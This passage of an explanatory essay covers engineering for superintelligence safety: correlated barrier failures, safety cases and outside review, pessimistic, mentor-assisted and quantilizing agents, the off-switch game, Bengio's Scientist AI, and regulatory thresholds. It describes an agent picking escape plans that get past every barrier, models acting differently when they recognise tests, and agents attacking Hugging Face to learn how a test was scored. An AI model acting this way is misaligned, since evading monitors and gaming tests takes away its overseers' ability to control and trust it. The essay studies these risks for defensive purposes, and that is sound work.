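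Engineers have a simple model for this. Let p be each barrier's failure rate and β the share of failures that come from a cause affecting all the barriers at once. For two barriers,

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009², or about once in 925.

| Number of barriers | All failures independent | 10% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
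| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 999 |

In the last column, a third barrier adds almost no protection. Keeping two barriers and halving the share of common failures to 5% would help more, reducing the chance of a joint failure to about one in 1,700.

Carlucci and colleagues identify several ways in which the safeguards at an AI company could weaken together. One set of company policies controls the developers' standards, the agent's permissions, the code review and the alarm thresholds. Pressure to work faster can loosen all of these over several months, even if each change seems reasonable. A new model can make the monitors outdated overnight. A human reviewer may read the agent's explanation before the code, then look mainly for confirmation that it is right.

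The company can partly remedy these problems by building its monitors on different models, having one reviewer examine the code without the explanation, and making someone outside the product team responsible for the alarm thresholds. These steps don't guarantee independence, but the barriers can help even if β is above zero.

### An agent that looks for the gaps

The calculation also assumes that the agent does not choose actions based on whether they will get past the barriers. Suppose an agent has 10,000 possible plans for escaping control, and two barriers each fail to stop 1% of them, independently of each other. On average, one plan gets past both, so an agent that picked a plan at random would succeed one time in 10,000.

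An agent that could work out which plans would succeed needs only one to exist. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

With 100,000 possible plans, the chance that at least one gets past both barriers is over 99.99%. The barriers are as good as before, and their errors are still independent across the full list of plans, but not across the plans the agent would choose, because it selects the ones where both barriers fail.

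This is an extreme case, because a real agent would not know every weakness in advance. If it had to experiment, each failed attempt would give people a chance to notice and shut it down. Detection therefore helps even when a barrier is imperfect, provided somebody responds. If staff ignored the alarms and the agent tried one random plan a minute, it would find a successful plan in about a week on average. A company that stopped at the first serious alarm and investigated would be much safer than one that fixed the obvious weakness and carried on.

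Present agents often fail conspicuously, so barriers can offer real protection against them. They offer less against a superintelligence, which might find a barrier's weakness without experimenting, or practise on a copy first. Hazard analysis also has this problem. Carlucci and colleagues note that the method they used to study gradual weakening assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate that assumption.

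### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case sets out the reasons to believe that a system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. It has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and several other industries have adopted them.

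*Safety Cases* (2024) arranges the main arguments for AI roughly by how capable a system they could cover.

| Argument | Main claim | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system is not capable of causing a catastrophe | It has abilities that testers did not find |
| Control | It could not cause one with the safeguards in place | It finds a gap in the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | It would behave well even though it could do great harm | Its good behaviour does not carry over to a new situation |
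| Deference | Other AI systems have verified that it is safe | Those systems are wrong or misaligned themselves |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability arguments and warned that the other arguments still lacked well-established methods. This is a serious problem for superintelligence, which would almost certainly be too capable for an inability argument. A control argument would have to assume that people could contain something much better at planning than they are. The remaining arguments, trustworthiness and deference, depend on alignment.

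In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say they think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In other industries, a safety case begins when development does and continues until the system is retired, while AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model. They contrast this with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. They also criticise a published example that uses test results as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the results to the claim.

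Feakins and colleagues fear that without the whole process, companies will produce "paper safety", documents written to approve a decision already made. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher they cite, has a similar worry but concludes that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

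Their criticism is largely right, but AI developers would find it hard to follow aviation's example. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker wing spar changes the load the wing can bear, but nobody can yet calculate how another month of reinforcement learning will change a model's goals. A company can record every training decision and still not know which ones made the model safer, so its safety case will have to depend more on tests than an aircraft manufacturer's would.

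### A published case and its outside reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most developed public examples. Its section on misalignment has eight numbered claims that combine several of the standard arguments. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, that they are very unlikely to have unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive, and that safeguards would probably prevent many possible catastrophes.

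The report partly answers Feakins and colleagues, because it covers how Anthropic trained the models as well as how they performed in tests. But Anthropic considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that the training produced severe, pervasive misalignment without anyone knowing. It reaches "very unlikely" by combining this judgment with three other lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests of the current ones.

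Like barriers, those lines of evidence can fail together. If models recognised tests and behaved better in them, Anthropic could be wrong about both the earlier models and the current ones for the same reason. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation, along with the possibility that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Its safeguards are a backup, but it considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has unknown, pervasive misalignment.

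Outside reviewers can find flaws that a company overlooks, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since a pilot in 2025. In that pilot, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised a later report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. In its most recent review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in the August report was low, but thinks the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

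How much a review adds depends on what the reviewers can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But reviewers who read only the company's account can easily miss what the company missed. The November review was a considerable improvement, because METR received extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

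Another weakness is that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, which Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers a long gap at the present pace. AISI discovered its incident with Mythos 5 less than two weeks after that date. Zvi also notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could request an external review of the report but had not done so.

### Space probes, reactors and hackers

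In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to three difficult engineering problems. Engineers cannot repair a space probe once it is far from Earth. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, because the reaction feeds itself. In computer security, attackers search for unusual inputs that the designers overlooked. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would combine all three difficulties, and that its developers understand it much less well than nuclear engineers understand a reactor.

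The comparisons with space probes and nuclear reactors do not establish MIRI's (2024) conclusion that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development will prevent a misaligned superintelligence from destroying humanity. Engineers have landed probes on Mars and run most reactors without a serious accident, but they did so partly by learning from earlier failures, such as the Mars Polar Lander and Three Mile Island. The comparisons are a strong argument against relying on a superintelligence before people understand it as well as engineers understand probes and reactors, but a much weaker argument that people never could.

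Kaindl and Ferdigg specialise in requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and writing down what a system must do. In *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), they doubt that earlier safety research would help much with superintelligence, because that research deals mainly with hazards in the system's environment and failures of its functions. But they think ordinary requirements practice will "most likely be sufficient" for controlling what a superintelligence can do, for instance by confining it or shutting it down when a test detects danger. They expect giving it the right motives to be much harder, partly because it may set new goals for itself.

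They seem too optimistic about control. Writing down a requirement is usually easier than making sure a system always meets it. For example, Anthropic's testers meant to cut off internet access but did not. A superintelligence might also find a way around a requirement the engineers had met.

One reader of MIRI's statement offered a more promising reply, saying that the takeover argument would become considerably more complicated if AI systems roughly as capable as people existed for several years before vastly superhuman ones. Engineers could use those years somewhat like a series of test flights, with AI systems helping to find the faults. The engineers would need enough time and help they could trust.

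Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a reason to use ordinary engineering even if it cannot make superintelligence safe enough. They measure reliability in "nines":

number of nines = −log₁₀(chance of failure)

A system that fails once in 100 times has two nines of reliability (99%), and one that fails once in 1,000 has three (99.9%). If the chance of an existential catastrophe were a constant 1% a year, the average wait would be 100 years. Adding a nine would cut the yearly chance to 0.1% and extend the average wait to about 1,000 years. For Hendrycks and Mazeika, no number of nines makes a permanent catastrophe acceptable, but each additional nine is very valuable.

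But engineering that makes accidents ten times rarer may reduce the risk from an intelligent opponent by much less, so computer security is the most worrying of the three comparisons. Companies with skilled security teams still discover holes after attackers have used them. They can then repair the damage, but a superintelligence that got through such a hole might prevent them from doing so.

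## Can a system be designed to be careful about hazards nobody foresaw?

Established safety engineering mostly puts protection around a system. Some researchers want to change how the system itself makes decisions, so that it avoids disasters its designers didn't foresee. Several of their designs come with proofs, but these depend on conditions nobody yet knows how to meet for a superintelligence.

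### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with a large collection of world-models. Each model predicts what the agent will observe, and how much reward it will get, after any series of actions. The agent gives every model a degree of belief and revises these beliefs as evidence comes in. An ordinary agent would choose the plan with the best average reward across all the models. The pessimistic agent works differently:

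1. It takes the models in order of belief, likeliest first, until their combined belief exceeds a chosen number β.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of those models predicts.
3. It follows the plan whose worst case is best, unless it hands the decision to a mentor, such as a person.

Suppose the agent runs a chemical plant and could switch to a new catalyst. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

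| World-model | Belief | Reward with new catalyst | Reward with old catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new catalyst works very well | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| It works fairly well | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| It corrodes the tank, which bursts | 0.07 | 0 | 0.6 |
| It has little effect | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An ordinary agent would switch, because the new catalyst's average reward is about 0.80. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent needs the three most likely models to pass the threshold (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.97). These include the burst tank, so the new catalyst's worst case is 0 and the agent keeps the old one. With β = 0.85, the two most likely models are enough. The agent ignores the burst tank, so the worst case is 0.8 and it switches. Even with β = 0.95, the agent would ignore a disaster with only a 3% chance, so a designer worried about extinction would want β much closer to 1.

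Pessimism alone would limit the agent to what it already knew, so it also learns from the mentor. It is more likely to let the mentor decide when it thinks the mentor might earn much more than the highest worst-case reward among its own plans, and it always does so if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and almost never needs to ask for help.

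Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Imagine a twin of the real world that is identical until some event occurs, after which all reward is zero forever. Before the event, no observation can distinguish the twin from the real world, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the twin into account, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The theorem gives a bound:

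chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time ≤ (1 − β)/w

Here w is how much belief the agent gave the twin at the start. The event can be anything that a program with limited time and memory could recognise from the agent's history, even if nobody has described it or thought of it. But w may be tiny. If it is one in a million, keeping the chance below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999.

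The theorem applies equally to good unprecedented events, such as a cure for cancer. Cohen and Hutter reply that a cautious agent can still outdo its mentor by exploiting patterns that people overlook. In their toy example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. This reply is fair for routine work but less convincing for what people most want from a superintelligence, much of which would be new.

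The design is also hard to put into practice. The theorem assumes that the agent's collection of models includes the real world. This is a mild assumption if the collection contains every world a computer could simulate, but then the calculations are intractable. A collection small enough to handle probably leaves out the real world. Cohen and Hutter neither offer nor test a practical algorithm for a powerful agent, though they hope that approximations will keep some of the benefits.

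### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without world-models and rely more heavily on the mentor. Their agent never learns how risky its actions were. It can only ask what the mentor would do in its present situation. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances in each round, so an agent that is 99.9% safe per round has a chance of

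0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

of surviving 1,000 rounds.

Most learning algorithms are unsuitable for this because they only make mistakes rare on average. An algorithm that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds is right 99.9% of the time. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving them all is about one in 23,000.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose share of rounds spent asking a mentor for help shrinks towards zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough period, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. To see why, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with one right action out of two, and knowing the answer for one kind reveals nothing about the others. Over a million rounds, the agent asks for help with 1,000 kinds and has to guess for the rest, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. If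 each wrong guess has a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about one in 77,000.

Asking for help works if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent can learn. The mentor's rule must belong to a known family that is simple enough by a standard measure, such as the VC dimension. This is the largest number of situations for which every possible set of answers matches some rule in the family. When the VC dimension is used, the situations the agent meets must also not be too concentrated on a few hard cases. In the hopeless example, the family can match any set of answers to all 10,000 kinds of situation, so the agent has no pattern to learn.

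The method also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation must be nearly as safe as asking again:

loss of safety from copying ≤ L × distance between the two situations

where L is a constant. The agent then follows its best guess at the mentor's rule in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones, along with a few random questions to improve its guesses. As the planned number of rounds grows, both its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks shrink to zero.

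That result is only about avoiding catastrophe, which an agent could perhaps manage by doing nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends it to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. In the paper's example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that can only experiment has no safe way to find out which is which. If the agent can ask a mentor for help, then under much the same conditions as before, its average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare.

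However, the questions may take a very long time to become rare. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, this gives the following bounds for a million rounds.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of rounds in which the agent may have to ask |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
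| 100 | 93% |

An agent using a computer would need far more than 100 numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also assumes the agent can tell perfectly how similar two situations are. A capable model can misjudge this badly, as Claude Mythos 5 did in 2026 when it treated the real internet as an elaborate simulation.

A superintelligence might also face choices that no human mentor understands. Cohen and Hutter offer a partial answer. A mentor may fail to recognise that someone else's complicated plan leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to arrive at such a plan alone. An agent that copies the mentor's choices is therefore also unlikely to arrive at one, but an agent that seeks approval for its own plans lacks this protection. The copying agent, however, gives up most of the advantage of being smarter than the mentor.

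### Optimising less hard

A quantilizer also starts from ordinary behaviour, but it tries to improve on it by a limited amount. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at MIRI. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the agent needs a baseline, such as a list of actions weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks the actions by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the baseline, so

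expected harm ≤ expected harm of the baseline / q

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Someone who instead searched for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one every time.

The earlier Goodhart's law example, in which a bug adds 100 points to the score of one option in 1,000, can illustrate the trade-off. The average option has a true value of 0.

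| q | Chance of picking an option with the bug | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

A moderate q gets most of the benefit here. But the more unusual the achievement people want, the smaller q has to be. If only one in a billion baseline plans would cure a disease, reliably picking such a plan requires a q of about one in a billion. At that q, the bound gives no protection against disasters that are equally rare in the baseline.

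The guarantee also weakens when the agent makes many choices. If it quantilizes three times with q = 0.1, a particular harmful sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the baseline. A designer can avoid this by having the agent choose one whole plan, but then the baseline must consist of whole plans that are safe enough on average. People have few examples of such plans for tasks they can't do themselves.

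An agent told to stop at a "good enough" result might reach it by building another agent that maximises without restraint. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would rarely do this if such delegation is very unusual in the baseline. This is an advantage over only telling an agent when to stop.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that the bound is useful only if the unmeasured part of the outcome has an upper limit. Otherwise, a few demonstrations with enormous hidden benefits could make the average look fine even if the highest-scoring ones were terrible. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

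Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with bad proxies. An ordinary optimiser gamed all three; in one, an agent rewarded for leaning forward fell over instead of hopping. Quantilizers did better than the optimisers in every task, but they clearly beat imitation only at hopping, and did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. Pinball was the only task covered by the theory's guarantee. One reason the results fell short of the theory is that the quantilizers had to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts, so they only approximated the ideal version. These small tests are encouraging about bad proxies, but they provide little evidence about a system that can plan around its designers.

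### An agent that is unsure of its objective

An agent could also treat its stated objective as evidence about what people want, without assuming that it is exactly right. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) how this could give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. It has three choices:

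act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

switch itself off: 0

let the person decide: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does best by deferring, because a person who knows the answer will allow the action only if it is good.

People make mistakes, though. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 7 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 30%. If the robot were 99% sure the action was good, it would defer only to a person who erred less than 1% of the time. An agent that has learned a lot about people could therefore stop deferring to them, which is dangerous if it is confident of the wrong thing.

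Supporters of the approach reply that an off switch is less necessary for an agent that has correctly learned what people want. They would also start the agent with a wide range of possible objectives so that it does not become certain too soon. This helps only if the range includes something close to the right objective, much as the pessimistic agent's set of models must include the true one.

Uncertainty also does not necessarily make an agent defer to people. OpenAI's agents were unsure how their test was scored, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out. The off-switch robot defers because it is uncertain about what people want and treats the person's decision as the best evidence of that. Developers would have to train this attitude into a real model, which is a narrower version of the original alignment problem.

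A related design has avoided an unforeseen hazard in a very simple simulation. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an agent a reward function written for a landscape without lava. When lava appeared, the agent treated the reward function as no guide to lava and planned a cautious route around it. The landscape had only a few types of terrain, whereas an agent on the internet would have to identify which of countless features its designers had overlooked.

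### Proving safety before acting

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers prove a system safe before using it. The method combines a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a precise safety requirement, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the requirement in the model. For an insulin pump, the model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, and the requirement would be that blood sugar stays within a certain range.

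A requirement like this can cover causes nobody listed, because it describes the safe condition rather than the ways of leaving it. But the proof covers only what the model allows for. If the patient takes a new drug that interferes with insulin, and the model doesn't allow for such an effect, the pump can kill the patient even though it was proved safe.

Designers can prepare for unforeseen hazards by allowing for unknown disturbances up to some size, and by having the system switch to a simpler, well-understood controller when observations stop matching the model. This approach is sound for a pump, but for a superintelligence the model might have to include politics, biology and the behaviour of other AI systems, and no one knows how large an allowance would be enough.

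Engineers have proved useful properties of small systems. In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified some properties of 300-unit neural networks designed to avoid aircraft collisions. Language models are far larger, and "harmless" is much harder to define than a safe distance between aircraft. AI's recent progress in mathematics should make the proofs easier to find, leaving the model and the requirement as the main difficulties.

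### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, would rather avoid building a superintelligent agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would understand and predict the world without trying to change it. In *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (June 2025), Booth reported that Bengio was launching a nonprofit, LawZero, to create it. Scientists could use it to suggest hypotheses. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio also suggests using it to check ordinary AI agents, by asking it whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm and rejecting the action if so.

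*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the central part of its design, the Predictor, should work. Software first separates facts from claims in the training data. For example, a web page that denies that smoking causes cancer becomes a record that a certain person made this claim on a certain date. The Predictor has to explain why people make the claims they do, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true. When someone asks whether smoking causes cancer, the Predictor gives the probability that it does, rather than imitating what people say.

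Developers must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail might start a panic that makes it fail. If developers rewarded forecasts for coming true, they could end up with a system that makes its own forecasts come true. The Predictor therefore learns from a fixed set of data. What happens after a forecast can be added to the data for a later version, but only as an ordinary record.

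Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to do with the predictions. It withholds an answer or blocks an action if

ln(odds of harm if it goes ahead) − ln(odds of harm if it does not) > α

With α = 2.3, this blocks anything that would multiply the odds of harm by more than about ten. Developers describe the harm in ordinary language, so they don't have to list all the ways it could happen.

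Like any trained network, the Predictor might turn out to have a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely to end in disaster, using the bound

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of possible Predictors that would be dangerous, among those that fit the training objective about equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training could multiply this share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false assurances. If a harmful plan needed 40 of them, and each occurred independently in half of all possible Predictors, only about one Predictor in a trillion would give all 40. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards the effects of an answer, so it gives dangerous Predictors no direct advantage. With C = 1,000, training could raise the chance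 of a dangerous Predictor in this example to about one in a billion.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the safety case depends on whether both are small. The 40 false assurances might not be independent, since a single mistaken belief could produce them all. Training could also favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if whatever makes a network good at predicting also tends to give it goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such accidental effects are possible. Their theorem assumes that these effects remain limited, which they support with a plausible argument but no measurement.

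Some critics expect that even a system whose only goal is accurate prediction would seek power, since more computers and a more predictable world would improve its predictions. Bengio and colleagues answer that training on fixed data gives the system no reward for changing the world. Such training removes an important incentive that present agents have, but it doesn't prove that a goal of seeking power could never form.

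Another objection is that the Predictor might detect a danger and not report it. The design requires it to write out some of its reasoning as statements it must also rate as true or false, which makes a false explanation harder to keep consistent. Bengio and colleagues accept that information it cannot put into words might stay hidden, so this only partly solves the problem.

The proof's most important limit for unforeseen hazards is that it measures safety by what the data could reveal. If nothing in the data suggests that a new substance is toxic, even a perfectly honest Predictor could allow it. The Predictor should at least report its uncertainty, and a strict threshold could then block the action. But too strict a threshold would also block most new research, which is a problem for the pessimistic agent too.

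The proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that use the Predictor, and companies mostly want agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that extending the design to agents is current research. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with other, partly independent checks, so that no single system decides whether, for example, an agent's software patch goes ahead. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is one reason LawZero has recruited a prominent board.

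The Scientist AI was still far from complete in late 2026. Bengio and colleagues state what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but give no finished algorithm for it. In late November, LawZero still described guardrails for other AI systems as something it expected the Scientist AI to provide. LawZero has published experiments on ordinary language models. In one, models of up to 32 billion parameters could often tell when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. It has also proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind the safety case. These could begin with small models, well before anyone has to rely on a Predictor to assess a superintelligent agent's plans.

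## Who decides how much uncertainty is acceptable, and by what rule?

No existing design or method can show that a superintelligence would be safe. Someone therefore has to decide whether to build one anyway, and how much uncertainty to accept. Regulators in older industries have faced similar decisions, and often made them by setting a numerical limit.

### Numbers for aircraft, capabilities for AI

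American and European aviation regulators allow a system failure that would destroy an airliner only if it is "extremely improbable", which means about once in a billion flight hours or less. The figure came from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the risk:

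1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

They also reject any design in which a single failure could cause the disaster, however unlikely that failure is.

AI developers have no comparable accident records, so their frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below come from the companies' 2025 frameworks.

| | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
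|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Catastrophic failure more than about once in a billion flight hours | The regulator does not certify the design |
| US nuclear reactor | Core damage more than about once in 10,000 years | The regulator looks harder at any change that adds risk |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model could open new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
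| Google DeepMind, "critical capability level" | The model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions | A review of the safeguards before release |

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models.

OpenAI came close to its higher threshold last summer. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against superintelligence, describes what followed. OpenAI said its coming Astra model might have a critical level of cyber capability. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed such thresholds, which OpenAI denied. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical for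 cyber capability. The threshold probably led to better security, but it did not prevent the model's release, and OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough.

Bilge adds that a threshold applied only at release can come too late, because testers have to run a model to find out what it can do. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and others were still in training.

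Regulators could apply an existing limit on the risk of death to AI. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, considers a yearly chance of death of one in 10,000 the most that an industry should impose on a member of the public. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying that way equals the risk of extinction. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would therefore exceed the limit a hundredfold. It would be hard to show that a superintelligence meets the limit, because clean test records and expert estimates establish so little.

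Neither kind of threshold deals well with a hazard nobody has identified. Aviation's billion-hour figure applies to failures engineers have listed. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so another dangerous ability might not cross any threshold. The ban on single points of failure is more useful here, because a second layer of protection can work even when nobody foresaw why the first would fail.

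### Three rules for the same choice

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build a superintelligence. The values below are invented, and p is the chance that the system is dangerous.

| | The system is safe | The system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −1,000 |
| Wait | 0 while the wait lasts | 0 while the wait lasts |

**Expected value.** The government weights each outcome by its probability:

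value of building now = 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

This is positive if p is below about 9%. Someone who puts the danger at 1% would build, but Irving, who puts it at roughly 50%, would not. The answer also depends on how bad the disaster is: if it counts as −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, building is worthwhile only if p is below about 0.01%. The rule weighs harms and benefits sensibly once somebody supplies the numbers, but it is easy to forget that the numbers were guesses.

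**Worst case.** The worst result of building is −1,000 and the worst result of waiting is 0, so the government waits. The government doesn't need to estimate p, which helps when experts disagree so much. But it would keep waiting for as long as anyone could imagine a disaster. The rule gives no weight to the benefits of building, and it may also make waiting look safer than it is. If a less careful company could build the system in the meantime, the worst result of waiting is −1,000 too, and the rule no longer favours either choice.

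**Waiting for information.** Now suppose the government can wait two years while researchers study the problem. The delay reduces the benefit of a safe system from 100 to 80. The research recognises a dangerous system with probability r, and never rejects a safe one. If the government builds after a favourable result, then

value of waiting = 80(1 − p) − 1,000p(1 − r)

If the danger is still too great after a favourable result, the government does not build and the value is 0.

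| Chance of danger | Build now | Wait, research catches every dangerous system | Wait, it catches half | Wait, it catches none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| 5% | 45 | 76 | 51 | 26 |
| 50% | −450 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, building now is better than never building, but waiting is better still if the research catches more than about 38% of dangerous systems. If it catches none, the delay only loses 19 points. If the chance that a system is dangerous is 1%, even perfect research doesn't justify a two-year delay. If the chance is 50%, research that catches half of dangerous systems is not enough, because a system that passed would still have a one in three chance of being dangerous.

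So people who disagree about waiting may be disagreeing about r. Irving argues that some of the most important evidence will come too late, which would make r small for the hazards he worries about most. r is probably smaller still for unknown unknowns, since researchers would have to discover them by accident or through very open-ended exploration. The calculation also assumes that no rival builds during the wait and that people act on the findings.

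### What delay costs

The 20 points lost by waiting represent people who would have lived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants companies to slow down.

Some rough arithmetic shows how both can be reasonable. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a two-year delay would cost 12 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

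12 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.14 percentage points

If the system could prevent half of all deaths, the figure would be about 0.7 points. Counting future generations would considerably strengthen the case for delay, but counting AI's other benefits would weaken it. A delay may not lower the chance at all if nobody learns anything or improves any safeguard during it.

### Who can stop a model in December 2026?

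In the United States, AI companies still make most of these decisions. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms more critically, as instructions to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

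The accord now has some deadlines. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October a federal task force told companies to report incidents. In early December the task force and the companies set dates for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

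| Rule | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
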